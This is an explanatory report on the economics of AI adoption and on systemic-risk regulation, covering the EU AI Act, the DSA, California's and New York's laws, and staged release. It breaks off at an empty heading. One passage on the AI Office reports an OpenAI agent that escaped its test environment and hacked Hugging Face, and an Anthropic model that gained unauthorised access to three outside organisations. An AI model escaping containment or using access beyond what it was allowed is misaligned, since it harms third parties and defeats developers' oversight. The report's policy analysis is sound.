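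*One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the more optimistic view that the US has entered the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. Productivity falls or stagnates at first, because companies pay people to work out how to use a new technology, and rises once they succeed. Furman also thinks in terms of a J-curve. In the Yicai article, he estimates that perhaps 10% of companies have found ways to achieve large gains, while most have not yet used AI on a large scale and some are less productive for now. He expects labour productivity growth to reach about 2.5% a year, far below the 10% some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

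A J-curve is hard to test before the gains arrive, because early figures would be disappointing whether the gains come later or never. The two customer support studies make it likely that gains will come, but they don't show how large they will be.

GDP also misses some of the benefit. RAND, a research organisation, points out that GDP largely leaves out the value of useful advice from a free chatbot, because no money changes hands. GDP also leaves out many of the harms, such as the distress of somebody whose face appears in a fake nude picture.

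### Where benefits and harms differ

Users get much of the benefit of a general-purpose model because they decide when it is worth using, while some of the harm can fall on people who never chose to use it. This is a reason to expect too much use. But outsiders also benefit. A proof helps people who have never used the model that found it, and the best support agents made their colleagues more productive. Where outsiders gain more than they lose, private decisions lead to too little use.

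Benefits also tend to come gradually, as companies learn to use a model, whereas correlated failures come all at once. Suppose AI raises a firm's output by 1% on 99 days out of 100 but stops all work on the other day. The gains almost make up for the lost day. In a hospital, treating slightly more patients on the 99 days wouldn't come close to making up for turning away emergencies on the other.

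There are exceptions here too. A better model or a security fix can help everyone within a day, and people may lose skills so slowly that nobody notices for years.

Adopting AI quickly can cause harm even if nothing malfunctions. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy that can retrain only a limited number of workers at a time. AI eventually displaces the same number of workers at any speed of adoption, but fast adoption creates longer queues for retraining, and some people give up looking for work. In the model's main scenario, shortening the transition by 70% raises the share of displaced workers who persistently leave the labour force from 8% to 26%. The remaining productivity gain at full adoption would have to be at least 7.2% for the faster transition to be worth it. These are model results rather than forecasts, and they depend on how many people the economy can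 retrain. They still show how one firm's decision can harm workers elsewhere, since each worker it displaces lengthens the queue for retraining.

Some harms are permanent. Nobody can bring back the dead, recall a downloaded model or make stolen medical records secret again. Waiting for more information can therefore be worthwhile even if a technology looks good on average.

But delay can also do permanent harm. If a diagnostic model would save 1,000 lives a year (an invented number), a two-year delay would mean 2,000 deaths that the model could have prevented. These people would die of ordinary diseases, so hardly anyone would blame the delay, while a death caused by the model could lead to a lawsuit. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to be too cautious.

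Delaying adoption also reduces income. Suppose AI raises annual productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.5%, as Furman expects. If the acceleration starts a year late and the economy never catches up, output is about 1% lower in every later year. For the United States, that is more than $300 billion a year at the current size of the economy. The loss is much smaller if AI keeps improving during the delay, because companies can go straight to the better version.

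### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how quickly a society should adopt a technology that promises faster growth but might turn out to be dangerous. In their model, the economy has many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one that improves faster.

The new technology has a probability μ of leading to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have very harmful uses. If a disaster lies ahead, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. A sector that still uses the technology after the disaster causes damage worth D times what the technology produces, and D differs from sector to sector. A sector that already uses the technology when the disaster strikes has a probability η of being unable to switch back, in which case the damage continues forever.

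Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely that one will. In the paper's numerical example, the probability that a disaster will ever come (μ) starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives at a rate of 5% a year (λ). After 30 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 5%.

A sector should adopt the new technology as soon as the extra output outweighs the expected loss from getting stuck with it. This gives a damage threshold, L, and at any given time the sectors with D below L should adopt. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, the threshold is

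L = 1 + (r − g₁)[(1 − R)/(μλη) − R/(r − g₀)].

Here R is the old technology's output divided by the new one's, g₀ and g₁ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies, and r is the rate at which society discounts the future. The formula applies when D is at least 1, which means the damage after a disaster outweighs everything the new technology produces.

μ falls as the years pass without a disaster, and R falls as the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. Both declines raise the threshold, so the sectors should adopt the new technology one after another, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. If they all adopted it at once and a disaster followed, many would be stuck with it.

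### Accounting and social media

This example compares two sectors with invented damages, where D is 1.5 in accounting and 4 in social media. The other numbers come from the paper's example. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, and both start at the same level. Society discounts the future at 4% a year, and half the sectors would be unable to switch back.

In year 30, if no disaster has happened, the new technology produces about 20% more than the old one. The chance that a disaster arrives within the next year and leaves a given sector stuck is about 0.13%. Discounted to the present, the loss would equal 93 years of current output under the old technology for accounting and 307 years for social media. Multiplying by 0.13% gives an expected loss of about 12% of a year's output for accounting and 40% for social media. The 20% gain exceeds the expected loss for accounting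 but not for social media, so adoption in social media should wait.

The formula gives these adoption dates, assuming no disaster happens first:

| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting (D = 1.5) | Year 24 | Year 28 |
| Social media (D = 4) | Year 40 | Year 54 |

Surprisingly, both sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology later than the slower-growing one. By year 30, the faster-growing one produces 72% more than the old technology, so the gain from adopting it is 3.6 times as large as with the slower-growing one. But the expected loss for social media is 8.6 times as large. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, almost as fast as society discounts it, so future damage counts for more. If all goes well, the benefits in the distant future are also very large, so a delay of a few years hardly reduces their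 total value.

This result holds only if the damage is large and grows in proportion to what the technology can do. For sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner, because the new technology will eventually be worth using there even after a disaster.

The dates also depend heavily on the discount rate. At 5% instead of 4%, social media should adopt the slower-growing technology around year 33 and the faster-growing one around year 28. Faster growth would then bring adoption forward in this sector, even though the damage is still large. It would delay adoption only in sectors with more damage, where adoption comes later. Economists disagree about the discount rate by well over one percentage point, so a government can't use the example to decide whether progress in AI is a reason to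 slow down.

Several other assumptions make waiting look more attractive. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so society loses nothing at first by waiting. If it were 15% more productive from the start, which was the gain in the American customer support study, accounting should adopt the slower-growing version about ten years sooner. The technology also improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, whereas real AI companies pay for research partly with money from customers. The initial disaster probability of 20% is set at twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that nobody knows the true values.

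The argument for adopting in stages is more robust than the specific dates, because it assumes only that some damage is irreversible, that sectors differ, and that there is some chance of learning about the danger in the meantime.

### Why one rule for all sectors usually fails

Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage, which is the externality in premise 5. Suppose social media companies would bear damage of only 1.2 times output, since misinformation that harms a democracy may still be profitable for a platform, while accounting firms would bear the full 1.5 times. With the slower-growing technology, social media companies, the more dangerous sector, would adopt first, in year 21, which is 19 years too early. Accounting firms would adopt in year 24, at the right time.

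A tax on using the new technology delays both sectors, but if the rate is the same for both, social media companies still adopt first because they have less to lose from a disaster. A tax high enough to hold them back until year 40 would delay accounting firms even longer, and society would lose more than 15 years of higher output. If a ban ends for everyone in year 24, social media companies adopt 16 years too early, and if it ends in year 40, accounting firms adopt 16 years too late.

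A separate tax for each sector would solve this, but the government would need to know the damage in each one. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a simpler alternative, a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors can adopt freely and the others must wait until a set date. In this example it works perfectly if social media waits until year 40. In general it can improve on no regulation but isn't always the best policy. A single tax can be enough if the sectors that would do the most damage to society would also do the most to themselves, because firms then adopt in the right order and the tax only has to correct the timing.

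General-purpose models make sector rules harder to apply than the theory suggests. An accounting firm and a social media company may use the same model, and somebody can use the firm's account to write misinformation. A rule can bar the social media company from building the model into its platform, but it can't easily stop people from using the model elsewhere and posting the results on the platform. Such harms depend on who has access to the model at all, not on which sectors have adopted it.

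### Gans's reply: some harms appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger by waiting. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" because researchers can discover harms without anyone adopting the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) considers what happens if people can discover harms only by using the technology. Society then learns nothing by waiting, and early adoption has the extra benefit of revealing whether the technology is safe.

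His model has two periods. Adoption brings a benefit in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage that exceeds the benefit. The more widely people use a harmful technology in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the harm before the second.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, the possible damage is 3, the probability of harm is 35% and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, adoption isn't worth it, because the expected net benefit is 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05 per period.

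Now suppose that full adoption would reveal any harm by the end of the first period and that people could then stop using the technology. They lose 0.05 on average in the first period, but in the second they continue only if the technology is safe. The second period is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.65 × 1 = 0.585, and early adoption is worth 0.535 in total. Even a fairly pessimistic government should want people to adopt the technology, because the expected loss from trying it is small compared with the value of what they learn.

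If laboratory tests could find every harm during the first period, waiting would be slightly better than learning from use, at 0.585. But if they found only half of the harms, waiting would be worth 0.27. With these numbers, tests have to catch about 92% of harms for waiting to be better.

The comparison changes if adoption is irreversible. Full adoption then has a value of −0.095, because people have to live with the harm they discover. The best level of early adoption is 46%, with a value of about 0.09. So even a pessimistic government may want some adoption to learn, while an optimistic one should adopt less than it would without the chance to learn. Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversibility is a reason for caution, but they disagree about whether anyone learns much by waiting.

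He thinks laboratory tests work best when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory and in the world, as with drugs or building materials, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to it. A test can show that a chatbot writes good school essays, but not how pupils will study or how teachers will set homework once everyone has one.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives historical examples of how hard it can be to move away from a harmful technology. Governments replaced leaded petrol and the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer once the harms were clear. But the switch from petrol cars to electric ones took many decades, although scientists had long known about the pollution. Gans argues that holding companies liable for harm is often better than banning a technology beforehand, because liability can adjust to what people learn. Liability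 works less well when the harm is too large for a company to pay for.

### What evidence would favour each side?

Acemoglu and Lensman's model fits better if researchers can find a harm before many people use the technology, if organisations find it hard to stop using it, and if the damage grows with capability. Cyberattacks meet some of these conditions. AISI's tests gave warning months before AI-assisted attacks rose, although real attackers seem to have relied mostly on known methods and cheap models.

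Gans's model fits better if harms surprise people who tested carefully, and if users can quickly undo their decision. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o seems to meet the second condition, since OpenAI withdrew it within days, but a test for flattery could probably have found the problem before release. The case is therefore better evidence that OpenAI's tests were incomplete than that people had to use the model to find the problem.

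A small share of adoption is enough to reveal ordinary faults through use. If 1% of a billion daily conversations go to a new model, a fault that occurs once in a million conversations still happens about ten times a day. This favours a staged release, at least for faults that users or the provider can recognise. Gans's model overstates how much use is needed to find ordinary faults, because it makes the chance of discovery proportional to the share of adoption.

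A small release reveals much less about systemic effects. It can't show whether investors will panic together when they all use the same model, or whether people will stop trusting evidence once anyone can fake it. Schools are a difficult case for both theories. Acemoglu and Lensman use them as an example of adoption that may be impossible to reverse, and Gans uses them as an example of a setting where laboratory tests miss the wider effects. If both are right, we may discover the harm only when it is too late to go back. Trying a model in some schools first would help, but it wouldn't reveal effects that appear only once every school uses it.

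Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning by modeling a company that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. They prove that an adaptive cap on how fast the technology may grow gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the learning process is. This is useful because a regulator rarely knows whether Gans's assumption or Acemoglu and Lensman's is closer to the truth. But such a cap may not give the best result on average, and a regulator would still have to measure how fast a general-purpose model is spreading.

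How much people learn from using AI also depends on how they use it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how individual companies adopt AI, argues that not every early deployment teaches something valuable. What a company learns from fully deploying one system may apply only to that system, whereas a company that runs a pilot comparing several models can learn things that remain useful after it switches. The paper is about what companies learn for their own benefit. They have less reason to look for harms to other people, so faster adoption will reveal those harms only if someone else is looking for them.

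For many decisions, the most useful evidence would be how easily an organisation can stop using a model. In the American customer support study, agents who had been using the assistant still did better during its outages than before they first got it. They had learned from it, so the company could have gone back to working without it. A company that has dismissed most of its support staff can't go back so easily, even with the same assistant.

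## How do laws decide which models pose systemic risk?

A government that wants stricter rules for some models has to identify those models, preferably before they cause harm. According to Recital 110 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they don't create duties.

The recital describes systemic risk more broadly than the binding definition does. It covers aggregate harm, cascades and dangerous capabilities, and its examples include major accidents, help with weapons, cyberattacks, harmful bias, disinformation and an event that starts a chain reaction affecting a whole city.

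### What counts as a systemic risk in the AI Act

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
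- It can spread on a large scale along the value chain, for example from a model to the products that companies build on it.

The value-chain condition fits the way products inherit faults from a shared model. The requirement that a risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities is harder for such faults to meet. If cheap old models misread dates as often as frontier models do, the risk of misread dates isn't specific to those capabilities, however many hospitals and banks it affects.

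The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, and Hacker and colleagues consider how strictly to read "specific." If it means that weaker models don't pose the risk at all, hardly any risks would qualify, because people can also use older models for cyberattacks and disinformation. Almost all risks would qualify if they only had to come from something frontier models can do, such as writing text. Hacker and colleagues conclude, with some regret, that the risk probably has to be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.

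Suppose (with invented numbers) that a weaker model gives an amateur a one-in-a-million chance of making a dangerous pathogen, and a frontier model gives a one-in-10,000 chance. On this reading, that risk is systemic because the more capable model makes it much higher. If weak and strong chatbots both give dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 10,000, that risk isn't systemic, even if it harms more people.

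The definition also depends on what competitors release. When better models come out, last year's model is no longer among the most advanced, so its risks may stop counting as systemic even though the model and its users haven't changed.

Hacker and colleagues also object to the condition about the EU market, because large-scale discrimination can do serious harm without having a commercial effect that is easy to demonstrate. They would read "market" broadly, to include the fundamental rights that EU law protects within it, but they admit that the wording isn't conclusive.

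### Training compute and designation

Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission, the EU's executive, therefore doesn't have to prove each of the conditions above before a provider comes under the stricter rules.

A common rule of thumb for language models is that training compute equals 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the numbers a model learns during training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. Under Recital 111, the total also includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, so a company can't stay below the threshold by calling part of the training something else.

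A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. The provider can try to rebut the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII gives the criteria:

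- the number of parameters
- the size and quality of the training data
- the compute or cost of training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, autonomy and access to tools
- impact on the EU market through reach
- the number of registered end users

The law presumes a high market impact once a provider has made the model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This presumption alone doesn't classify the model as posing systemic risk, because market impact is only one of the criteria. The threshold is also low, since 10,000 is about one in 3,000 of the EU's more than 30 million businesses.

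The count of registered business users can also be misleading. A software company that builds a model into its product counts as one business user, even if 50,000 firms buy the product. A company that lets anyone download an open-weight model without registering may have no registered business users.

### What providers of these models have to do

All providers of general-purpose models have duties concerning documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds four for models with systemic risk. The provider has to:

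- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing, selling or using the model
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack

A Code of Practice from July 2025 describes in more detail how to do this. Providers can voluntarily follow it to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. Providers that don't sign must show another way that they meet the same legal duties.

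The Code names four risks that signatories must always analyse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before release, signatories compare the estimated risk with a limit they chose in advance. Choosing the limit early makes it harder to change after a bad result, but signatories still decide for themselves how much risk to accept. Independent evaluators normally have to test the model as well. A signatory can skip this if it shows that the model is about as safe as one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

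Of the four listed systemic risks, only manipulation has much to do with everyday use of a chatbot. Discrimination and false information are not on the list. Providers have to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will have much effect in practice.

The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents may not cover some cascading failures. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, an infringement of fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. An outage that stops payments for ten hours is serious but not irreversible, so the provider may not have to report it unless it also causes one of the other harms.

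### Enforcement since August 2026

The Digital Omnibus, which has amended the AI Act since 27 July 2026, did not weaken these provisions. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not the duties for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. The consolidated text keeps the 10²⁵ threshold and the original wording of Article 55.

The Omnibus gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT and its models therefore largely have one supervisor under the AI Act. The change doesn't cover a hospital product that runs on another company's model, so oversight based on its use remains divided.

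The Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict access to the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). 3% of Anthropic's revenue from the first half of 2026 alone would be about $490 million. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

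The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 recipients, and that some concerned safety and others copyright. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

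The hardest case so far involves two incidents from the summer, and legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to them. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Euronews report, describes how the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them formal requests.

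The Act can be read either way on whether it covers models before release. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research and development before putting them on the market. If the OpenAI model was still at that stage, the company could argue that the Act didn't cover it. But Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that arise during development, which would make little sense if the Act didn't apply before release.

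The Office also depends on what companies tell it. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post, according to 高雅's Yicai article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

### What a compute threshold gets wrong

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls the 10²⁵ figure the most concrete of the EU's ways to identify these models. A company can calculate the compute before training starts, but it can test capabilities only once a model exists. A small developer also knows without expensive testing that it is far below the threshold.

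However, compute is only a rough proxy for capability, and the relation between the two keeps changing. Companies can afford more training compute each year, and better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, while the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After two years, the leading models take 16 times as much compute as before, but a developer can match the original leading models with a ninth of the compute they took.

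The Commission has to update the threshold when necessary, but in this example it isn't clear whether to raise or lower it. The threshold would have to rise to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to cover only the most advanced models, or fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ to cover every model that can do what the most dangerous models of two years ago could do. The legal definition supports raising it, because it ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become less dangerous when a better model comes out.

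People can also make a model more capable after training, without changing its training compute. It can solve harder problems if it has more time for each one, or if other software lets it use tools and check its own work.

Another problem is that the Commission can designate a model only if it is general-purpose, so a narrow tool could fall outside these rules however dangerous it was. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model for designing proteins, meets or exceeds many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but a model that works with proteins instead of human language may not count as general-purpose. The paper finds the law ambiguous on this point and argues that Recital 98 may allow a wider reading.

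### The status of widely used weaker models

The Act is least clear about whether a widely used model with mediocre capabilities poses systemic risk. Recital 111 supports the view that it can, because a model should count as systemic if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". In a set of questions and answers, the European Commission agrees that some models below the frontier may pose systemic risks through their reach.

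Article 3(65) of the AI Act, however, defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, which suggests that reach alone isn't enough. If the Commission designated a weak model purely because of its reach, the provider could argue that none of the model's risks meet this definition. The Commission's guidelines wouldn't settle the dispute because, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges, they are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

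Hacker and colleagues suggest separating the definition of systemic risk from the decision about who has duties, which the Act combines. The law could define systemic risk without mentioning the frontier, and then state openly that the duties apply only to models above a certain size or to companies above a certain revenue. Legislators may have good reasons to spare small companies or to concentrate on the likeliest sources of harm, but exempting a model for these reasons doesn't make it safe.

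### A proposed test for reach

Röttger and colleagues propose a way to measure reach so that the Commission could use it alongside other criteria. For each general-purpose model, every organisation that offers access to it would report three monthly figures:

- registered users of a chatbot or other interface who sent the model more than N requests
- for interfaces without registration, internet addresses that sent more than N requests
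- customers who sent more than N requests from their own software

N should be higher than one, to leave out people who tried the model once, but low enough to include casual users. The authority would then add up the reported user counts for each model and compare the total with a threshold, probably in the millions. Organisations with few users wouldn't have to report. Röttger and colleagues expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of organisations.

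Suppose a developer's chatbot has 3 million registered and 400,000 unregistered users in the EU, and 2,000 companies connect their software to the same model. One of these companies runs a homework app with 1.5 million pupils. The developer sees the app as a single customer, so its figures add up to 3,402,000. The app's maker has to report the pupils separately, which brings the total to 4,902,000. If half the pupils also use the chatbot, the total counts 750,000 people twice. Röttger and colleagues expect such double counting to be negligible overall, and it would matter only for models close to the threshold.

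They rejected easier sources of data. Downloads and social media mentions measure popularity rather than use. Surveys don't work well either, because people may know that they use ChatGPT but not which version of which model answers them.

A weakness of the test is that it counts each model's users separately. A provider could divide 6 million users among four slightly different versions, and each would have only 1.5 million. The authority would need a rule for treating closely related versions as one model. Counting people is also becoming less informative, because one person with a team of agents may use a model more than a thousand people asking for recipes do.

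The test also doesn't account for how critical a model's uses are. Röttger and colleagues don't settle whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these monthly reports.

Even if the test worked perfectly, the duties it triggers might not address the harm. Röttger and colleagues examined a draft of the Code and found most duties general enough to cover bias as well as dangerous capabilities. But the Code emphasises risks that come from frontier capability. The provider of a popular but mediocre chatbot might have to check whether the chatbot can help build a nuclear weapon, while nobody checks that it treats political parties fairly.

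### Forty-five million users

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), already bases stricter duties on number of users. These duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

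The harms it has to assess are much closer to those of everyday use, including illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors, and users' physical and mental well-being. The 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic would be an obvious subject for such an assessment, although flattering people requires no unusual capability.

OpenAI will also have to pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The duties cover much that the Code of Practice treats as secondary.

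It's unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA's obligations cover. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of its search function, more than three times the threshold for designation, but many conversations don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the decision doesn't appear to separate search from chat. They think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but the Commission hasn't clarified this yet.

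The DSA also applies to a service, not to a model. If a bank connects its loan software to the model behind ChatGPT, the bank's applicants don't count as ChatGPT users, so the DSA doesn't protect them. According to Hacker and colleagues, the DSA deals with harm that spreads among a platform's users, while the AI Act deals with harm that spreads from a model into other companies' products.

The AI Act and the DSA can overlap when a platform contains a model, as X contains Grok. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the provider's work under the DSA generally counts as fulfilling the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues worry that assessing the platform and the model separately would miss risks that arise only when the two are combined.

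### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, use compute and revenue instead of reach. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. Most of their duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a start-up with an equally dangerous model has far fewer duties.

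Both laws aim at catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model also has to contribute in one of a few ways:

- by giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or acts equivalent to crimes such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
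- by escaping the control of its developer or user

Most of the systemic effects in the five premises fall outside this definition. SB 53 counts only damage from a single incident, so a million small separate harms don't together count as a catastrophe. A bias that keeps the same applicants out of every job isn't on the list. New York also excludes losses in the value of shares, so a repeat of the 2010 flash crash wouldn't qualify.

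The laws mostly require disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or sooner if people are in immediate danger. Neither law requires the state to approve a model before release. New York's legislature had passed a version that banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but removed the ban in negotiations with the governor.

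New York's fines are small for companies of this size, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $3 million in less than an hour on average. Publishing a framework may still have some effect, because outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did.

### The voluntary framework in Washington

At the federal level, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that it works as one in practice.

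In June the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After this, a company will probably want the government's agreement before it launches anything expensive, whether or not the law requires it.

Two cases are not many, and a company can apparently still release a model without asking, whereas it can't sell a medicine without approval. But in one respect the arrangement may be worse for companies than formal licensing, which normally has published criteria and a way to appeal. The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the government would not disclose details of the framework, so outsiders can't tell how the government chooses models or what would make one fail.

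### What the triggers leave out

A law's trigger largely determines which kind of harm it can address. A compute threshold can cover a powerful model with only a hundred users, which the DSA would miss, while the DSA can cover a popular service that runs on a weak model. None of these triggers measures whether many organisations depend on the same model or could replace it quickly, although correlated failures and cascades depend on both. The EU's criterion of 10,000 business users comes closest, but it counts a business the same whether it uses the model for minor tasks or for payments.

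| Rule | Trigger | Harm covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Capabilities at the frontier, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Risks specific to high-impact capabilities, with four named in the Code of Practice | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Illegal content and harm to rights, elections, public security, minors and well-being | Assess and reduce risks, undergo audits, give researchers data |
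| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in listed ways | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same compute and revenue thresholds as California | Nearly the same as California, excluding losses in share value | Similar to California but in more detail, report incidents within 72 hours |
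| US federal framework | Leading models, with no published details | Not published, though the June withdrawal concerned national security | Voluntary government access up to 30 days before release |

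## Which other safeguards fit each route to systemic harm?

Laws aimed at systemic models mostly require providers to test them and report accidents. This can reduce rare failures and dangerous capabilities, but it does little for a hospital whose provider goes offline or an applicant rejected by 20 similar models. Those problems need different safeguards, which someone other than the provider often has to put in place.

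### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the provider gives a new version to a small share of users, compares its failures with those of the old version, and extends it to everyone only if the comparison goes well.

Suppose a new version has a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. The provider notices after 50 failures and then needs a day to restore the old version. If the new version handles all of the provider's billion daily conversations, the provider notices within minutes, but about 10,000 more failures occur before the old version is back. If it handles only 1% of them, the provider takes half a day to notice, but only about 150 failures occur in total.

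Releasing to 1% of users first delays the new version for the other 99%, and the provider has to pay to run two versions. A week at 1% covers 70 million conversations. In this example, the provider would probably miss faults rarer than one in 1.4 million conversations, so it has to keep monitoring after the full release.

The CrowdStrike crash is good evidence for releasing updates in stages. The company sent the faulty update to all its customers at once, and their computers crashed almost immediately. A first stage of 1% would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for such updates. But staging is harder to justify for an urgent security fix, because every stage leaves the remaining customers open to attack for longer.

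Restoring an old model does not reverse what an agent has already done using the new one. If the agent has paid the wrong supplier, somebody has to get the money back. Companies can limit this damage by making agents wait before irreversible steps, though this loses some of the speed that made them attractive.

Tests before release also can't cover techniques that people invent afterwards. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers watch public leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media for new ways to get more out of a model, then retest the model.

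### Reporting incidents to someone who can compare them

If the hospital, the bank and the school reported their misread dates to the same body, with the name and version of the model, that body could suspect a common cause after a handful of reports. Under current rules, they might not report the errors, and any reports would mostly go to different authorities.

Finance is further ahead. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. No single bank could have worked out from its own records how often outside suppliers cause technology failures across the sector. Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, writes that they caused a third of the failures in the first annual report on these incidents.

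Reporting an incident takes staff time, usually when staff are busiest. Firms also worry about publicity, so they may describe an incident as vaguely as the rules allow. Aviation authorities have dealt with this by letting pilots report near misses confidentially. A similar system for AI would have to cover the companies that build products on a model, because the model's provider often can't see what went wrong in a customer's product.

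### Second opinions

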